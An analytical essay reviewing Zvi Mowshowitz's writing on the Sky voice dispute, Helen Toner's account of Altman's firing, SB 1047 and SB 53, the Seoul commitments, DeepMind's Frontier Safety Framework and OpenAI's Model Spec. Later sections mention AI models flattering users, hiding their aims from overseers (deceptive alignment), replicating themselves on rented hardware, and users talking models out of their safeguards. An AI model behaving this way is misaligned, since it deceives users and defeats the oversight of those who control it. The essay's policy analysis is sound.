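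On 22 May the Washington Post, citing documents, recordings and interviews, reported that OpenAI had hired the actress in June 2023, about three months before Altman first approached Johansson. The actress's agent said OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or the film. The actress already sounded like Sky in her early voice tests. This evidence settles the questions about imitation, adjustment and training in OpenAI's favour, as far as outsiders can settle them, but it doesn't show why OpenAI picked her from more than 400 applicants.

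NPR asked a laboratory at Arizona State University to compare Sky with about 600 actresses. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98 percent of the others, though Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell often scored closer. So the resemblance was real but not unique. Mowshowitz had argued that a company choosing five voices from 400 auditions can get a close match without any imitation. If about one voice in fifty is as close to Johansson's as Sky is, 400 auditions would include about eight such voices.

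Every voice resembles some film star's, so Sky's resemblance to Scarlett Johansson is odd only because hers was the voice Altman wanted. With two or three female voices among the five, one would resemble hers by chance about one time in twenty, or somewhat more often if the casting call already favoured warm voices like hers. Mowshowitz therefore had good reason to suspect that someone at OpenAI chose Sky with *Her* in mind, but he couldn't prove it, and doing so would be less serious than copying Johansson after she had refused.

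In his post of 28 May, Mowshowitz accepted that OpenAI had probably not told the actress to imitate anyone and that Sky might be her natural voice. He still thought OpenAI could have looked for a voice like Scarlett Johansson's, and he found it absurd that an employee who had worked on the voices heard no likeness. He disagreed with people who said that OpenAI's critics owed it an apology, except where those critics had accused it of the specific things the Washington Post had ruled out. He had come close to making such an accusation himself in his argument about the law.

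### The singers' cases

Mowshowitz, who says he is not a lawyer, thought Johansson would win in court because two singers had won before her. In the 1980s, Bette Midler refused to sing one of her hits in a Ford commercial, so Ford's advertising agency hired an imitator. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court ruled that advertisers may not deliberately imitate a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product. Two years later, in *Waits v. Frito-Lay*, a jury awarded Tom Waits $2.475 million over a Doritos radio advertisement. Frito-Lay's agency had hired a man who impersonated Waits on stage, and its staff were worried enough about the likeness to ask a lawyer, who advised caution.

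Mowshowitz called Midler's case a direct parallel, "down to asking for permission, getting refused, doing it anyway". The casting dates don't fit the parallel, because Ford's agency looked for an imitator after Midler refused, whereas OpenAI had already cast its actress when it asked Johansson. Both agencies had also paid for an impression. *White v. Samsung* (1992), which he didn't cite, suits his argument better. The same appeals court let the game-show host Vanna White sue over an advertisement that showed a robot in a wig and gown. Samsung had not used her face or voice, but the robot was plainly meant to make people think of her. Johansson's lawyers could have argued that Altman's post was also meant to make people think of Johansson.

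Mowshowitz relied on GPT-4o for parts of his case. He gave it a selection of the evidence that Johansson's lawyers would present, along with OpenAI's denial, and its estimate of the probability of a coincidence was below 10 percent. He also asked how many professional actresses OpenAI would have to audition to expect a nearly perfect match, if the actresses knew the target voice. GPT-4o's answer was one, with a 50 to 80 percent chance of success. These numbers add nothing to the evidence. The first depends on what he put in the prompt, as he partly admitted, and he wrote the prompt before the Post published the casting dates. The second has no data behind it. He kept his own opinion when GPT-4o's answer differed from it. He would have put Johansson first on any list of non-political voices to protect, but she was not in GPT-4o's top 50, and its ranking for her rose only to somewhere between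 10th and 20th when *Her* was taken into account.

Mowshowitz's best point is that OpenAI itself had proposed such a list, because this doesn't depend on what anyone at the company intended. On 29 March 2024 OpenAI wrote that any broad release of synthetic voices should come with a "no-go voice list" that blocks voices too similar to those of prominent people. It was writing about a voice-cloning tool, and Sky was already six months old. But a journalist had warned an OpenAI executive about the likeness the previous September, and the company still used Sky for its biggest launch of the spring.

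Johansson does not appear to have sued, so no court has ruled on any of this. OpenAI left Sky out when it released its new voice mode that autumn.

### Laws that rely on friction

Mowshowitz also wanted Johansson to win for a broader reason. He argues that laws and customs rely on friction. Breaking a rule, or exploiting a gap in it, takes time, skill and nerve and can damage a person's reputation, so society can live with loose rules and patchy enforcement. AI removes much of that effort and risk.

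He expects AI to cause two kinds of trouble. If it could detect every offence, full enforcement of existing laws would bring ordinary life to a halt, because people count on officials to overlook small things. And tricks that do little harm while few people use them could become ruinous if AI let everyone use them. One of his examples is credit card bonuses. A patient person can make decent money by opening one card after another, and banks tolerate this because most people capable of it have better things to do. The bonuses even work as a small subsidy for people with more time than money. If software collected them for everyone, the banks would have to end them.

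The same argument applies to voices. An impersonator in 1988 had to record each advertisement, whereas a company with a synthetic voice can make it say anything to millions of people at almost no extra cost. Mowshowitz also feared that if choosing a soundalike is legal, a company could clone a star's voice and claim that it had only held auditions. He wanted stars to be able to sell their voices to users who want to hear them, and he didn't want to ban cloning, since the tools are already freely available. He thought society could fix mistakes with voices as they appeared, because the damage is limited, but that this would not work for technologies that can do far more harm.

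The general argument is persuasive, but Sky is an awkward example of it. Courts had dealt with soundalikes long before AI, and a strict rule against them would hurt the actress who voiced Sky. She told the Post that people who knew her well had never compared her to Johansson. One of Mowshowitz's readers thought a company should be free to hire a real actor who happens to sound like a star, as long as it doesn't train on the star's voice. Mowshowitz would draw the line at appropriating a particular person's identity, especially to fool people. That would leave the actress free to take most jobs, but perhaps not this one, because OpenAI's chief executive posted the word "her" on launch day.

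### Toner's account of the firing

Some of the people Mowshowitz quoted thought the Sky episode also explained why OpenAI's board had fired Altman in November 2023. The board had said only that he was "not consistently candid". On 28 May 2024 Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to fire him, gave her reasons on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said that for years he had withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and "in some cases" lied outright (Fortune, 2024).

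Mowshowitz published a post on Toner's interview two days later and believed nearly all of what she said. A more sceptical review on LessWrong, *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, went through her claims one by one and found no decisive evidence. The reviewer ended up thinking slightly better of Altman.

Toner said the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Mowshowitz thought this was less shocking than it sounded, because hardly anyone expected the product to matter. In a staff betting pool, the highest guess for its first week was 100,000 users. He called not telling the board a serious failure of process that would not matter much by itself. Altman made a similar defence and added that developers had been able to use the underlying model for eight months. The LessWrong review asked whether the board had ever told Altman that it expected to hear about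 such launches.

Testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 only partly answered that question. Toner repeated her account and said she had not been surprised, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things", according to live coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). Shivon Zilis, a director at the time of the launch, said the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about it. Zilis has children with Musk and testified for his side. Her testimony shows that the directors objected after the launch, but not that they had set a rule beforehand.

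Altman had also not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in AI startups, although he called himself an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Mowshowitz considered this potentially a huge deal, since a director with a stake is not independent. After checking Toner's wording, he reported that Altman had withheld information about both the fund and ChatGPT but had not lied. OpenAI said it had put the fund in Altman's name because that was the quickest way to start, and that he had no personal investment in it. Altman gave up ownership in the spring of 2024.

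At the trial, Altman said he had held the role because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity and anyone else would have faced a tax problem (Lopatto and Field, 2026). He also said he had never received money from the fund. The LessWrong review found no public statement in which he denied any financial interest, only his reply to a senator's joke in 2023, "I have no equity in OpenAI." Musk's lawyer brought up this reply in court because Altman had not mentioned his indirect interests, according to The Mendocino Voice. The evidence supports Toner on the missing disclosure, but nothing public shows that Altman profited from the fund.

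Toner's claim about safety was the vaguest in 2024, and later evidence has strengthened it the most. She said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. Mowshowitz called this "repeatedly outright lying about safety practices", which went further than she had, and the LessWrong review pointed out that she had offered no details. Since then, several examples have come out:

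- The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that Altman had told the board a safety panel had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved one.
- Microsoft released an early version of GPT-4 in India before the required safety review was complete. In a 2026 post on the New Yorker's investigation, Mowshowitz quoted its finding that Altman left this out of many hours of briefing. The director Tasha McCauley heard of it from an employee as she was leaving. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* counts the release among the warning signs that led to the firing.
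- Murati testified that Altman wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*.

Mowshowitz thought the worst accusation was Toner's claim that Altman had lied to other directors to get her off the board. She said he did this after she published a paper in October 2023 that praised Anthropic and criticised OpenAI. According to the New York Times, Altman told the directors that McCauley wanted Toner gone, which McCauley called "absolutely false". Mowshowitz wrote that the board had to fire Altman if the accusation was true, though the chatbots Mowshowitz consulted answered that a reprimand might be enough. Altman said he "very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection.

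Sutskever's sworn testimony of October 2025, published on LessWrong as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, complicates Toner's story. He thought the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, had discussed removing her with Altman and had supported it at least once. So Altman did not invent all the opposition to her. That would not excuse him if he made a false claim about McCauley. At the trial, Musk's lawyer listed four witnesses, including McCauley, as having said that Altman lied to or misled them.

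### The executives and the review

Toner said two executives told the board in October 2023 that they couldn't trust Altman, spoke of "psychological abuse" and sent screenshots. Press reports identified the executives as Sutskever and Murati, but lawyers for both denied that their clients had approached the board. Sutskever's denial is hard to reconcile with his deposition. He said he had told the independent directors that Altman lied and set executives against one another, and that they then asked him for screenshots to support this. He sent them a 52-page memo as a disappearing email, and he testified that he had thought it appropriate to fire Altman.

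The deposition also weakens the memo as evidence, because most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had not spoken to the other people it named, and when OpenAI's lawyer asked why, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. The memo and Murati's complaints therefore count as one source for many of the incidents. Murati has since testified that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Yet in 2023 she had wanted him back, because she thought the company might fall apart and did not trust the board's process.

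Toner had weak support for her claim that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had fired him. Its co-founder Paul Graham replied that the firm had asked Altman to choose between running it and running OpenAI, and that he had chosen OpenAI. The LessWrong review called her claim false. Mowshowitz would have preferred "forced to choose", or perhaps "effectively fired". He admitted to a double standard on precision and said he didn't care.

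The two reviews differed mostly over how much a series of small incidents proved. Mowshowitz agreed with Toner that Altman could explain away any single incident and that only the pattern counted. At the trial, Toner again described a pattern, with "no one single cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). The LessWrong reviewer would accept an argument from a pattern but wanted more solid cases of medium-sized misconduct. That was a fair demand in May 2024, and Mowshowitz was too quick to treat Toner's word as confirmation. The later testimony supplies much of the missing evidence. Altman still disputes it, and ABC7 News reported that he spoke only of "misunderstandings" in court.

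Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, answered Toner for the company in 2024, saying he was "disappointed" that she kept returning to the subject. He cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had concluded that Altman's firing did not arise from concerns about product safety, finances or statements to investors. Mowshowitz noticed that Taylor had not disputed any of Toner's claims, and thought this came close to confirming them. OpenAI's summary of the review attributes the firing to a "breakdown in trust" and concludes that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", which does not rule out considerable misconduct. The company never published the findings. In 2026, after the New Yorker reported that new directors had received only oral briefings, Mowshowitz called the investigation "mostly fake". Sutskever, whom the investigators had interviewed, knew of no reason to doubt the independence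 of the two directors who oversaw it.

Mowshowitz could not understand why directors who had discussed the firing for weeks gave the staff almost no explanation. Toner said they had kept their plans secret because Altman would have done everything he could to stop them. Sutskever testified that the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced, and that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. When nearly all of the employees threatened to leave, they complained in an open letter that the board had never given them any written evidence, although the directors had Sutskever's 52-page memo.

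## Rules and promises for AI developers

OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. In the spring of 2024, legislators, governments and AI companies were trying other ways of controlling what AI developers do. Mowshowitz analysed four of them: the California bill SB 1047, the promises companies made at the AI summit in Seoul, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and OpenAI's Model Spec. Only his work on the bill dates from May. His posts on the other three were delayed until June, with DeepMind's framework covered on the 18th, the Model Spec on the 21st and Seoul on the 27th. The four differ mostly in what they oblige a developer to do and in who can check that the developer does it.

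### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Few people paid attention until late April, when angry objections spread across Twitter. Mowshowitz replied on 2 May with *Q&A on Proposed SB 1047* (2024), in which he went through every objection he could find, and then with a shorter magazine version, *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*

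At that point, the bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and to any model that performed about as well as that much computing power could be expected to buy in 2024. Mowshowitz thought this probably included no model then available. People who adapted somebody else's model had no duties, because responsibility stayed with the original developer. The developer of a covered model had to:

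1. protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and be able to shut the model down during training;
2. write a safety protocol that included tests for "hazardous capabilities";
3. after training, either certify that the model had no such capability or add reasonable safeguards against its use, and otherwise keep the model unreleased;
4. review the protocol regularly, report every year, and report any safety incident within 72 hours.

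The bill defined a capability as hazardous if it made certain disasters significantly easier to cause. It listed weapons that cause mass casualties, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage, and acts by an AI on its own that do as much damage and would be crimes if a person committed them. It also covered other threats "of comparable severity". A developer whose model was clearly weaker than one already accepted as safe could claim a "limited duty exemption" and skip most of the requirements.

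Developers would certify their own compliance, under penalty of perjury, and would not need anyone's approval before releasing a model. A new state office would collect the certificates and publish incident reports. Only the Attorney General could sue, and the penalty would rise with the cost of training the model.

Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz and others said the bill threatened start-ups and academic research. Mowshowitz answered that neither trains models of this size, and that anyone who can pay for such a training run can pay for the paperwork. He was still willing to waive the fees for small firms. He told people who feared prison for a mistake on a form that perjury means deliberate lying and that federal prosecutors bring only 300 to 400 perjury cases a year. The low number is weak reassurance, since a prosecutor with a grudge may use a law that others don't.

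The developer of an open model cannot recall its published weights or stop others from removing the safeguards. The bill's shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, which Mowshowitz considered a large favour to open models and a real gap in safety. He admitted that the bill might one day limit how capable open models could become. But if anyone can cheaply make a powerful model dangerous, he saw no reason to let its developer release it.

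The researcher Quintin Pope tried to show that a model would reach the damage threshold almost at once. Cybercriminals cause about $12.5 billion of damage a year. If 5 percent of them use the best open model, that model is involved in $625 million of damage, which is over the threshold even if the criminals would have done as much damage without it. Mowshowitz replied that ordinary fraud is not an attack on critical infrastructure, and that the model has to make the harm significantly easier. He thought the text already ruled out Pope's reading but wanted clearer wording.

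He also conceded two serious flaws in the bill. First, it put no limit on how much someone could retrain an existing model before it counted as a new one. A company could train Meta's largest open model further, using ten times the bill's threshold of computing power, and Meta would still be responsible for the result. Mowshowitz proposed making the new developer responsible once it had used a quarter of the original computing power or 10²⁶ operations, whichever was less. Second, the bill compared how hard it was to cause a disaster with a covered model to how hard it was without any covered model. If a model handled payroll so well that a criminal could afford to hire a bomb-maker, it had arguably made the bomb easier to build. He wanted to compare each model with covered models already known to be safe.

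Critics had a stronger objection to the word "reasonable". *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* argues that a developer could take precautions it honestly thinks are reasonable and then face a jury years later, when opinions about AI have changed. Mowshowitz answered that "reasonable assurance" is an ordinary auditing term for high but not absolute confidence, and that good faith was a complete defence. But in his own summary of the bill, that protection is clearest for developers who claim the limited duty exemption, which a California State Assembly committee soon proposed to remove. In *AI #70*, Mowshowitz blamed critics who had misread the bill and demanded the removal of a clause that could only make it less burdensome. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, another analysis on LessWrong, likewise concluded that the change raised costs without improving safety.

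Jessica Taylor, whose comments Mowshowitz also answered, doubted that any developer could honestly give such an assurance, because users can talk every existing model out of its safeguards. Mowshowitz agreed about the safeguards and wrote that developers should assume users will break them and judge the model by what it can do afterwards. He thought the models of early 2024 would pass that test and that some later model would not. After that, the bill would cap what companies could release. He thought such a cap would be right, but people who consider catastrophe remote saw it as a ban on progress, and no redrafting could have satisfied both sides.

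### The veto and SB 53

Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047* reports that the bill passed the Senate by 32 votes to 1 and the Assembly by 48 to 16. Legislators had softened it by then. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) explains that the August text created no crimes and allowed civil penalties only after actual harm or an imminent threat, although a court could still order a developer to fix a dangerous flaw.

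Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Mowshowitz had defended the computing threshold as the best available proxy for advanced capabilities. The May text also had a second test, based on performance, which would have covered some smaller models as training methods improved. The final text dropped that test and added a minimum training cost of $100 million. These changes were meant to reassure developers, but they strengthened Newsom's objection.

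A year later to the day, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which took effect in January 2026.

| | SB 1047, early May 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | over 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance | over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Main duty | reasonable assurance that the model lacks hazardous capabilities, or safeguards | reasonable care to prevent critical harm | publish a safety framework and follow it |
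| Ability to shut down | yes | yes | no |
| Outside audits | no | yes | no |
| Incident reports | within 72 hours | within 72 hours | within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Whistleblower protection | yes | yes | yes |
| Penalties | civil, plus perjury | civil, mostly after harm | up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 mainly kept SB 1047's disclosure duties. A company breaks the law if it ignores its own framework, but is unlikely to break it just by having a weak one. The whistleblower protection matters more than it did in SB 1047, because outsiders will rarely know whether a company follows its framework unless an employee tells them. The law bars developers from silencing or punishing staff who work on these risks and report a serious danger, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report inside the company. OpenAI's exit agreements had shown how easily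 a company could discourage people from speaking.

### The promises made in Seoul

Many large developers had already promised to publish such frameworks. Britain and South Korea announced these commitments on 21 May 2024, and the UK government published them as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The 16 signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu.

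Each company promised to publish a frontier safety policy, a plan that states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when a model has them. The policies were due by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. If it could not keep a risk below its threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. But the companies would choose the thresholds themselves, and the text included no penalty for breaking the promise.

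In AI #70, Mowshowitz summed up the summit as "Mostly: Diplomacy happened", but he thought the companies' commitments looked like an excellent start. He was struck by how much they resembled SB 1047, and asked why companies that had signed them would find the bill so terrible. He found only two substantial parts of the bill missing from the commitments, the shutdown procedure and the protection of unreleased weights. He was wrong about the weights, because the text he reprinted lists security controls for unreleased weights as an example of what companies should do.

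The larger difference is enforcement. A company can drop a promise when it becomes expensive, so it can rationally sign one while lobbying against a law with the same content. Mowshowitz quoted Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, as finding it "revealing how many people oppose regulation" that would make companies keep some of their Seoul promises. Hendrycks had a stake in the argument, since his centre's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

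In *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety policies, wrote that part of him found the commitment amazing, the best possible short of every company adopting one specific policy. But he noticed that people paid almost no attention to what the existing policies contained or whether companies were following them. That is a better criticism than any Mowshowitz made of the Seoul text, because publishing a plan achieves little if nobody reads it.

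Developers also had a poor record of keeping earlier promises. At the previous summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, four developers agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of them had not done so by late April 2024. Compliance had improved somewhat by the end of June, when Mowshowitz noted that the institute had tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release.

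He was less pleased with the scientific report prepared for the summit. He complained that nearly all of it dealt with jobs, deepfakes, privacy and similar concerns, and that it mentioned extinction once. But he did not support every strict proposal. The think tank ICFG wanted governments to ban "long-term planning agents" and open models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. Mowshowitz could not see how anyone would permit short-term planning but prevent long-term planning.

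Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies when they signed, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). A later edition counted twelve developers with published policies in 2025. Ten were among the original 16 signatories: the first three, Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. The other two, Magic and Nvidia, joined the commitments later. The other six original signatories were not on METR's list: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

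Just over 60 percent of the original signatories had kept the part of the promise that is easiest to check. This doesn't show whether any of them would stop a dangerous project. In 2026 SB 53 made publication a legal duty for the largest developers it covers, but it didn't bind the other signatories, who had only promised to publish.

### DeepMind's capability levels

Google DeepMind had published its policy four days before the Seoul announcement, in Dragan, King and Dafoe's *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (2024). The policy was built around seven "critical capability levels", which described abilities that would make a model seriously dangerous without extra precautions. They covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. For example, a model would reach the first autonomy level if it could acquire resources on its own and use them to run more copies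 of itself on rented hardware.

DeepMind planned to test each model for early signs of these levels every time its effective compute, its computing power adjusted for better methods, had grown sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. If it found any, the company would prepare to protect the model's weights and limit what users could get from the model. If a model reached a critical level before these measures were ready, DeepMind would halt its development and deployment.

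In *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), Mowshowitz thanked the company for publishing anything at all, since critics can improve a bad plan but not a missing one. He also liked that it covered all of Google, whereas OpenAI's policy did not bind Microsoft, which had access to all of OpenAI's models. He then agreed with Stein-Perlman, who had called the framework ["weak and unambitious"]. His main criticisms were these:

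- **The tests were too far apart.** Anthropic planned to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute and OpenAI at every twofold increase. Over a hundredfold increase, that means two tests at DeepMind, three at Anthropic and six at OpenAI. With wide gaps, a company has to trust that abilities grow smoothly between tests. Mowshowitz doubted, however, that OpenAI would really stop that often.
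- **The levels were too high.** He called the first autonomy level a "five alarm fire", and noted that OpenAI would stop training a model that reached it. The second level for machine-learning research was, in his view, simply the singularity, the point at which AI improves itself beyond human control.
- **DeepMind had no plan for what to do at each level.** It described several grades of security and several grades of restriction on users, but did not match them to the dangers.
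- **It considered only misuse by people.** It left for later the possibility that a model might itself pursue harmful aims. Mowshowitz disliked the suggestion that models are safe unless something specific goes wrong, because he expects the opposite.
- **Persuasion was missing**, though DeepMind had already tested Gemini 1.5 for it.

One commenter thought persuasion deserved less priority than the dangers DeepMind had listed. Another cited a talk in which a DeepMind researcher said the team was studying persuasion and misalignment but had not got far enough to list them.

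The framework also gave outsiders little to check. DeepMind would run and interpret the tests itself, and it listed the involvement of outside experts as future work. Stein-Perlman noticed that the framework never used the word "commit". Mowshowitz thought even firm wording would not be enough. He wrote in the same post that a safety framework a company doesn't follow "is worth nothing", and cited OpenAI's broken promise of computing power as a reason to doubt that company's policy.

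Later versions addressed several of his criticisms. According to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), the version of 4 February 2025 added deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. Version 2.0 also recommended a security level for each capability and extended the biological category to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The third version, in September 2025, added harmful manipulation, which covers much of what he had meant by persuasion. Google still decided for itself whether a model had crossed a capability threshold.

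### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec, which OpenAI first published on 8 May 2024, covers what a model should do in ordinary conversations, whereas a frontier safety policy deals with rare disasters. OpenAI intended the spec as guidance for the people who rate a model's answers during training, according to *Introducing the Model Spec*.

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec had three layers. The top layer contained three objectives: to help developers and users, to benefit humanity, and to reflect well on OpenAI. The second contained rules, such as obeying the law, protecting privacy and withholding dangerous information. The first rule was a chain of command, under which OpenAI's instructions outrank those of the developer who builds a product on the model, and the developer's outrank the user's. The third layer contained defaults, such as asking clarifying questions and not trying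 to change anyone's mind, which developers and users were supposed to be able to override.

In *On OpenAI's Model Spec* (2024), Mowshowitz called the spec a solid first attempt. He valued it largely because it let people tell an intended answer from a fault. He tested GPT-4 against the spec's claim that a model should be willing to argue that Stalin was a good leader. GPT-4 made the argument for both Stalin and Hitler, but it also listed drawbacks, even for Abraham Lincoln.

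One of Mowshowitz's harder cases was a user asking for tips on getting away with shoplifting. OpenAI wanted the model to refuse under the rule about complying with the law. Mowshowitz pointed out that explaining how a crime works is generally legal in the United States, as long as the explanation does not incite anyone to commit it, so the rule does not justify the refusal. The third objective does justify it, because a chatbot that coaches thieves makes OpenAI look bad. He accepted refusing for that reason but wanted OpenAI to admit it, because otherwise nobody can tell from the rule how the model should handle other cases, such as a novelist's question about a burglary. A commenter who had evidently worked on the document replied that this was a good point and that the firm rule should perhaps be about the model itself breaking the law.

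Mowshowitz mainly objected that OpenAI had put many things in the wrong layer. A rule forbade sexual content, though he thought adults should be able to ask for it. Several defaults worked as rules in practice. For instance, when a user asked whether taking fentanyl was bad, the recommended answer hinted at length that it was, because the model was not supposed to change anyone's mind. Mowshowitz thought the answer was yes and that a person who asks wants to hear it. He also wanted OpenAI to rank its objectives, so that a model would help users unless doing so would break the law, seriously embarrass OpenAI or do substantial net harm to humanity.

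OpenAI has since moved closer to Mowshowitz's position on the layers of rules. In February 2025 it placed all the rules within the chain of command, as Mowshowitz described in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, and let users and developers override most guidelines. In September 2025 it created a "root" level for rules that nobody can override in a conversation, and told models to give more helpful answers near a safety boundary instead of flat refusals, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. That update also added principles that AI agents should stay within the tasks a user has agreed to and avoid irreversible actions. Later updates covered delusions, emotional reliance on the model and users under 18.

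OpenAI did not adopt Mowshowitz's ranking. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it explained that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. OpenAI argued that a model that obeyed only the instructions it thought good for society would be imposing the company's morality on everyone. Mowshowitz had also opposed giving models a positive duty to do good, but he wanted them to refuse anything that did substantial net harm, whereas OpenAI preferred a short list of specific prohibitions.

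He had also proposed a default against flattery, even where flattery earns better ratings from users. OpenAI added a similar instruction in February 2025, two months before its flattering GPT-4o update. The rule did not prevent the flattery, but because of it, users could tell without inside information that the behaviour clearly violated OpenAI's own standard. In March 2026 OpenAI published test scenarios for measuring how well its models follow the spec.

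Mowshowitz suggested a simpler test of his own. OpenAI could publicly forbid its models to say a few harmless words, such as "shibboleth" and "bamboozle". Anyone who got a model to say one would prove that its safeguards could be broken, without publishing anything dangerous. The OpenAI commenter liked the idea.

Mowshowitz wrote that no document of this kind would help align an AGI, let alone something smarter, and that none of his changes could fix that. The commenter thought an AGI should still have a written specification, perhaps one about how to reason rather than what to answer, and asked what the alternative was. In 2026 OpenAI similarly argued that intelligence alone doesn't settle which values a model should follow and that people need a public text to argue about. That is a good reason to write the rules down, but it doesn't address Mowshowitz's doubt that a system smarter than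 its makers would follow them.
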